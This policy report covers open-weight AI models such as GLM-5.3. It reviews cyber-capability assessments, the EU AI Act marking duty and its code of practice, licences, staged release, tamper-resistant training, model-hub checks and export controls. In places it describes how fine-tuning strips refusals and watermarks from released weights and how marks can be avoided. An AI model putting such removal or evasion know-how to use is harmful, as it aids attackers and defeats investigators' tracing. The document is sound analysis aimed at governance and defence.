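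The report concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what attackers can do, and that defenders can also benefit from it. The report measures what the model can do in a test environment, not how many attacks have resulted from the model's release.

#### Replies to the report

CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. On the same browser benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model 100%, whereas Anthropic found a near-tie. The results differ partly because CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American result, whereas Anthropic used a model it had announced in April.

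Vonk, a Dutch blogger who usually argues for running models locally, accepted the main findings but questioned Anthropic's framing, because the company profits from the view that closed models are safer and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic's report says that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and does not mention the two-week delay. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, because Z.ai may have used the delay to add safeguards that other people could then remove. He also notes that the model needs data-centre hardware, so anyone misusing it must still pay to rent computers, though they no longer have to get through Anthropic's approval process.

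Tracing would help with only part of this problem. A site that hosts modified copies of GLM-5.3 could recognise them by comparing weights and test whether they still refuse harmful requests. Recognising the model's output in an attack would be much harder, because text watermarks work poorly in code and the victim may never recover the code.

### China's position

The Chinese government has supported open models without promising to keep them open. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and openness, which some observers took as a firm commitment. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi next called for risk awareness, security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

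Webster thinks open releases have benefited China by spreading its technology abroad, creating goodwill, helping start-ups attract money and talent, and putting pressure on American companies' prices. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so its decision to let them release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggests that it considered the risks acceptable.

Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent will change this. People in China pass through several layers of identity checks to get online, so the authorities could probably already trace anyone who used AI to organise large-scale opposition, and a mark in the model would add little. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a change of policy.

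In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology already released as open source and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry cited the misuse of AI to write malware as one reason for the controls. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the draft as a potential shift in policy. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in Singapore's *The Straits Times*, interpreted it as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open AI if it wished.

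Better tracing would not necessarily make Beijing more willing to allow releases, since it would not stop a foreign attacker from using a Chinese model against China. Text watermarks in Chinese models could also make foreign users worry that Beijing would obtain the keys and use them to recognise text the models generated abroad.

### Changes at Nvidia

By November, Huang, the best-known supporter of the campaign for open weights, had resigned as head of Nvidia and then returned. Gladstein writes that people in the industry had feared the company's support for open weights would decline without him.

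Gladstein also reports that Nvidia had acquired Hugging Face under Huang's leadership. Hugging Face is the obvious place to check uploaded models for their ancestry and for missing safeguards, so these checks would now depend on a company that has campaigned against premature restrictions on open models. Nvidia might still welcome the checks as an alternative to a ban, especially since it acknowledged in the letter it signed how hard modified models are to trace.

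## Laws and release conditions that could require marking or tracing

Several measures fall between banning open weights and releasing them freely. The table shows who has to act under each one, when, and whether the technology for it exists.

| Measure | Who acts | When | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking law | Provider of an AI system | Before offering the system | Works on hosted models; fine-tuning weakens marks in released weights |
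| Licence terms | Developer, then user | At download | Ancestry tests can show a breach if someone can inspect the weights |
| Gated download | Developer or hosting site | Before each download | Separate marks for each copy exist, but a recipient can erase some of them |
| Staged release | Developer | Before publishing the weights | Ordinary software watermarks work while the model is hosted |
| Tamper-resistant training | Developer | During training | Holds out only briefly |
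| Checks by model hubs | Hosting site | At upload | Ancestry tests on weights work well |
| Export controls | Governments, exporters, data centres | Before publication, or when someone rents computers | Needs no mark |

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the mark. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, even free of charge. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people use the output in the EU, but use that they could not foresee or did not authorise does not by itself create the duty.

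The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000.

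The conclusions below about who must mark apply only to the EU, not to California's AI Transparency Act or China's labelling rules. China also introduced general rules for generative AI services in 2023. According to *Beyond the Binary*, these cover both open and closed models but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

#### Weights alone are outside the duty

The AI Act exempts much open-source AI from its requirements, but not from Article 50, so a company that offers an open-source chatbot has to mark the chatbot's output. This duty applies to AI *systems*, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a model published on its own as a component of a system. A developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face therefore has no duty to mark anything unless it also runs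 a chat service on the model.

The Commission encourages developers of separate models to build in marking anyway. It also says that model-level marking may, where appropriate, be one of the measures that developers of the most powerful models use to meet their duty to reduce "systemic risk". This is the closest the guidelines come to requiring a mark in released weights, and developers can largely choose which measures to use. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

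#### People who alter a model

A company that retrains someone else's AI system on new data and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system and has its own duty to mark. The original provider remains responsible for the original system. A business that builds a chatbot from downloaded weights is also a provider under the general definition.

This puts the duty on the person best able to carry it out. Whoever runs the altered model also controls the software that generates its text, and can add a green-list watermark during generation regardless of what fine-tuning did to any watermark in the weights. But the duty works only for people who obey the law. The seller of an illegal chatbot may well count as a provider too, and has a strong incentive to leave the watermark out. The duty would not help the authorities find the seller, though it would let them charge another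 offence once they had.

The guidelines exempt very short text and source code, including its comments, which makes the law even less useful against misuse. A coding model therefore need not mark malicious code, which was the main offering of the criminal services described earlier.

#### What signatories of the EU code have to do

The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts in working groups chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show that its own measures are good enough.

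Signatories must put an invisible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Many phishing emails are shorter than that. Signatories must also attach digitally signed metadata to images, sound and formatted documents. Plain text has nowhere to carry this metadata, so it needs only the watermark.

The code also encourages model developers to provide "model watermarking". Here the term refers to a watermark added while the model is running, not to the methods for marking weights described earlier. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave this watermark out.

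The robustness tests have the same limitation because they cover only changes to the content. Signatories must check that their marks survive paraphrasing, translation, inserted characters and deliberate attempts at removal. The list does not include fine-tuning, merging or any other change to the weights, so a watermark could pass every test and still disappear after a few hours of training.

A regulator would probably struggle to demand more. The law requires only what is technically feasible, and under the guidelines a provider need not use technology that is undeveloped or unavailable. The "state of the art" does not necessarily include experimental research, and most watermarks trained into weights are still experimental.

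#### Access to detectors

The rules on detection are more useful to investigators. Signatories must provide a free detector, although smaller signatories may charge heavy users. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks, signatories may restrict the text detector to verified experts, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. This is a reasonable compromise on who should hold the key, since it gives likely investigators access without letting every forger test forgeries against the detector.

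A signatory that stops running a detector it developed, and does not replace it, must hand the detector to the authorities. Investigators could then still use it if the developer went out of business. Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service. Otherwise, someone with a suspicious text would have to try each company's detector in turn.

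The European Commission says that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. So a developer could not easily use Article 50 to justify a watermark that identifies each user.

### Conditions a developer can set

#### Licences

A licence can forbid harmful uses or require users to keep a mark in place, but it is difficult to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

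Some leading models have no such terms. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays with the files. The EU code accommodates such licences. Signatories normally have to prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but for open-source releases they need only say in the documentation that users should not remove them. The provision does not cover watermarks, so it has almost no effect on plain text.

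Ancestry tests could make licences easier to enforce against established companies. If a court ordered a company to hand over its weights, the developer could use a test to show that they came from the developer's model. The developer could do little about an anonymous account or a seller in a country that ignores the judgment.

#### Gated and staged release

With gated download, the developer or the hosting site checks who is requesting the weights before releasing them. The developer can then give each recipient a separately marked copy. Gating stops working after one leak, because anyone can then copy the leaked weights.

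In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues see this as a way to watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan before the weights are public. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was a short staged release.

Developers can learn from a hosted trial what people ask a model to do, but they learn much less about malicious fine-tuning, because users cannot retrain the model on their own computers until they have the weights. A developer could partly fill this gap by doing its own worst-case fine-tuning during the trial. OpenAI did this kind of fine-tuning before releasing gpt-oss. The trial is also the developer's last chance to build a watermark into the weights before releasing them.

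#### Training a model to resist alteration

In one common approach to tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make it less effective. The limit of several hundred steps mentioned earlier is about as long as the shortest fine-tuning runs in the watermark tests. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

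Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that fine-tuning has less harmful knowledge to bring out. Some studies found that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, but OpenAI's researchers found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. One filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

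Filtering seems to do little to preserve refusals. It may limit what an altered model can do, but an uncensored model could still write phishing emails, which require no specialist knowledge.

#### Tiers based on demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, Centre for Future Generations, July 2025) proposes basing how openly each model is released on an assessment of its risks. Developers would publish the weights only if they had credible evidence that the risks could be effectively reduced, and would restrict access where there was a credible threat of misuse.

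The proposal responds to the lack of a common release standard, which lets one company freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Even companies with safety frameworks do not always share their results. When the report appeared, Meta had recently released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own framework.

A tiered release scheme would need a test for each tier, and the choice of test would determine whether marking counted toward approval. At present, a text watermark would do little to justify releasing a dangerous model, because the developer could not promise that the watermark would survive fine-tuning. Marking each known recipient's copy differently could help more in a middle tier, where the developer gives the weights only to vetted laboratories.

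### Control after release

#### Model hubs and cloud hosts

A hub such as Hugging Face has the uploaded weights, so it can use the most reliable tracing methods without relying on a planted mark. A law could require the uploader to name the base model and the hub to check that claim with an ancestry test. The hub could also test whether uploaded versions still refuse harmful requests and label any that no longer do.

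Most of this is feasible now, but Article 50 does not obviously require any of it. Its duties fall on people who provide or use AI systems, and a site that hosts other people's files does not clearly fit either role. Hub checks would also miss files shared elsewhere. They would be most useful for stopping casual users from finding an uncensored model and for giving investigators a record of which version was derived from which.

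Cloud companies that rent out hardware for the largest open models are a second possible point of control. They could check who their customers are, but checking which models those customers run would mean inspecting their files, which raises privacy problems. This control would not cover smaller models, which can run on a laptop.

#### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible jailbreak of their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

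The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen the following day. These releases show that customers had alternatives. Lawfare calls the first one the market's reply, but the timing is poor evidence that the order caused anyone to create an alternative, because nobody can develop a model in a day or two.

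These were hosted models, so Anthropic could switch them off, which it could not have done with published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask, among other questions, whether a full ban on open weights could even be implemented.

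Computing power is an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint, and the government has since tightened its controls on it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Data centres therefore have to know who owns their customers. The rule could slow the training of new models abroad, but it does not target criminals who rent a few machines to fine-tune an existing model, and no part of it depends on marking models.

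### Who marks, and why others may not

Developers of closed models have started to act on the EU's rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text. Google announced that it was signing the code and pointed to SynthID, its own watermarking technology (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, 2026).

The situation for open weights is less clear. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers on 18 November, including Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which have all released open weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Hugging Face are not on the list. A signature does not show that a company marks its weights, because the binding commitments apply to the systems it offers. Companies that have not signed can still comply with the law by other means.

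The survey mentioned earlier reportedly found no provenance methods in the technical reports of ten leading model families from 2025, but it cannot settle the matter because it came before the marking duty took effect.

Developers have little commercial reason to put a mark in the weights. They have to do extra training, accept some loss of text quality and maintain a detector, while most of the benefit goes to others, such as mail services and fraud victims. A successful trace may also bring the developer bad publicity by linking its model to a crime.

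Competition from unmarked models makes this worse. Suppose that a share *s* of malicious users would normally choose the marked model, that a share *a* of those switch to an unmarked rival to avoid the mark, and that the detector still recognises a share *d* of the output after fine-tuning. The share of all malicious output that the mark reveals is then

$$s\,(1-a)\,d$$

If five equally good models are available and only one has a mark, *s* might be 20%. If half of those users switch and the detector catches 30% of the texts from the rest, it catches 3% of the total. If all five developers marked their models equally well, nobody could avoid the marks by switching, and the detector would catch 30%. The numbers are only illustrative, but one developer acting alone gains little because users can choose unmarked models.

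A rule would solve this problem if it covered everyone who publishes a capable model. The EU's rule leaves out models released on their own, and many of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies with good reasons to make adoption easy. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares their approach of giving the weights away and selling the products and services around them to Huawei's in telecoms. A mark that put off even a few users would work against that approach.

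The marking duty creates some demand for watermarks from legitimate customers. A European company that builds a chatbot on an open model has to mark its output and may rely on a watermark and detector from the model's developer, so a developer could attract such customers by supplying both. But the cheapest watermark that meets their needs is one added by the software that runs the model, because it requires no training and these customers don't want to switch it off. The law therefore encourages open-weight developers to supply the kind of watermark that a malicious user can most easily leave out.
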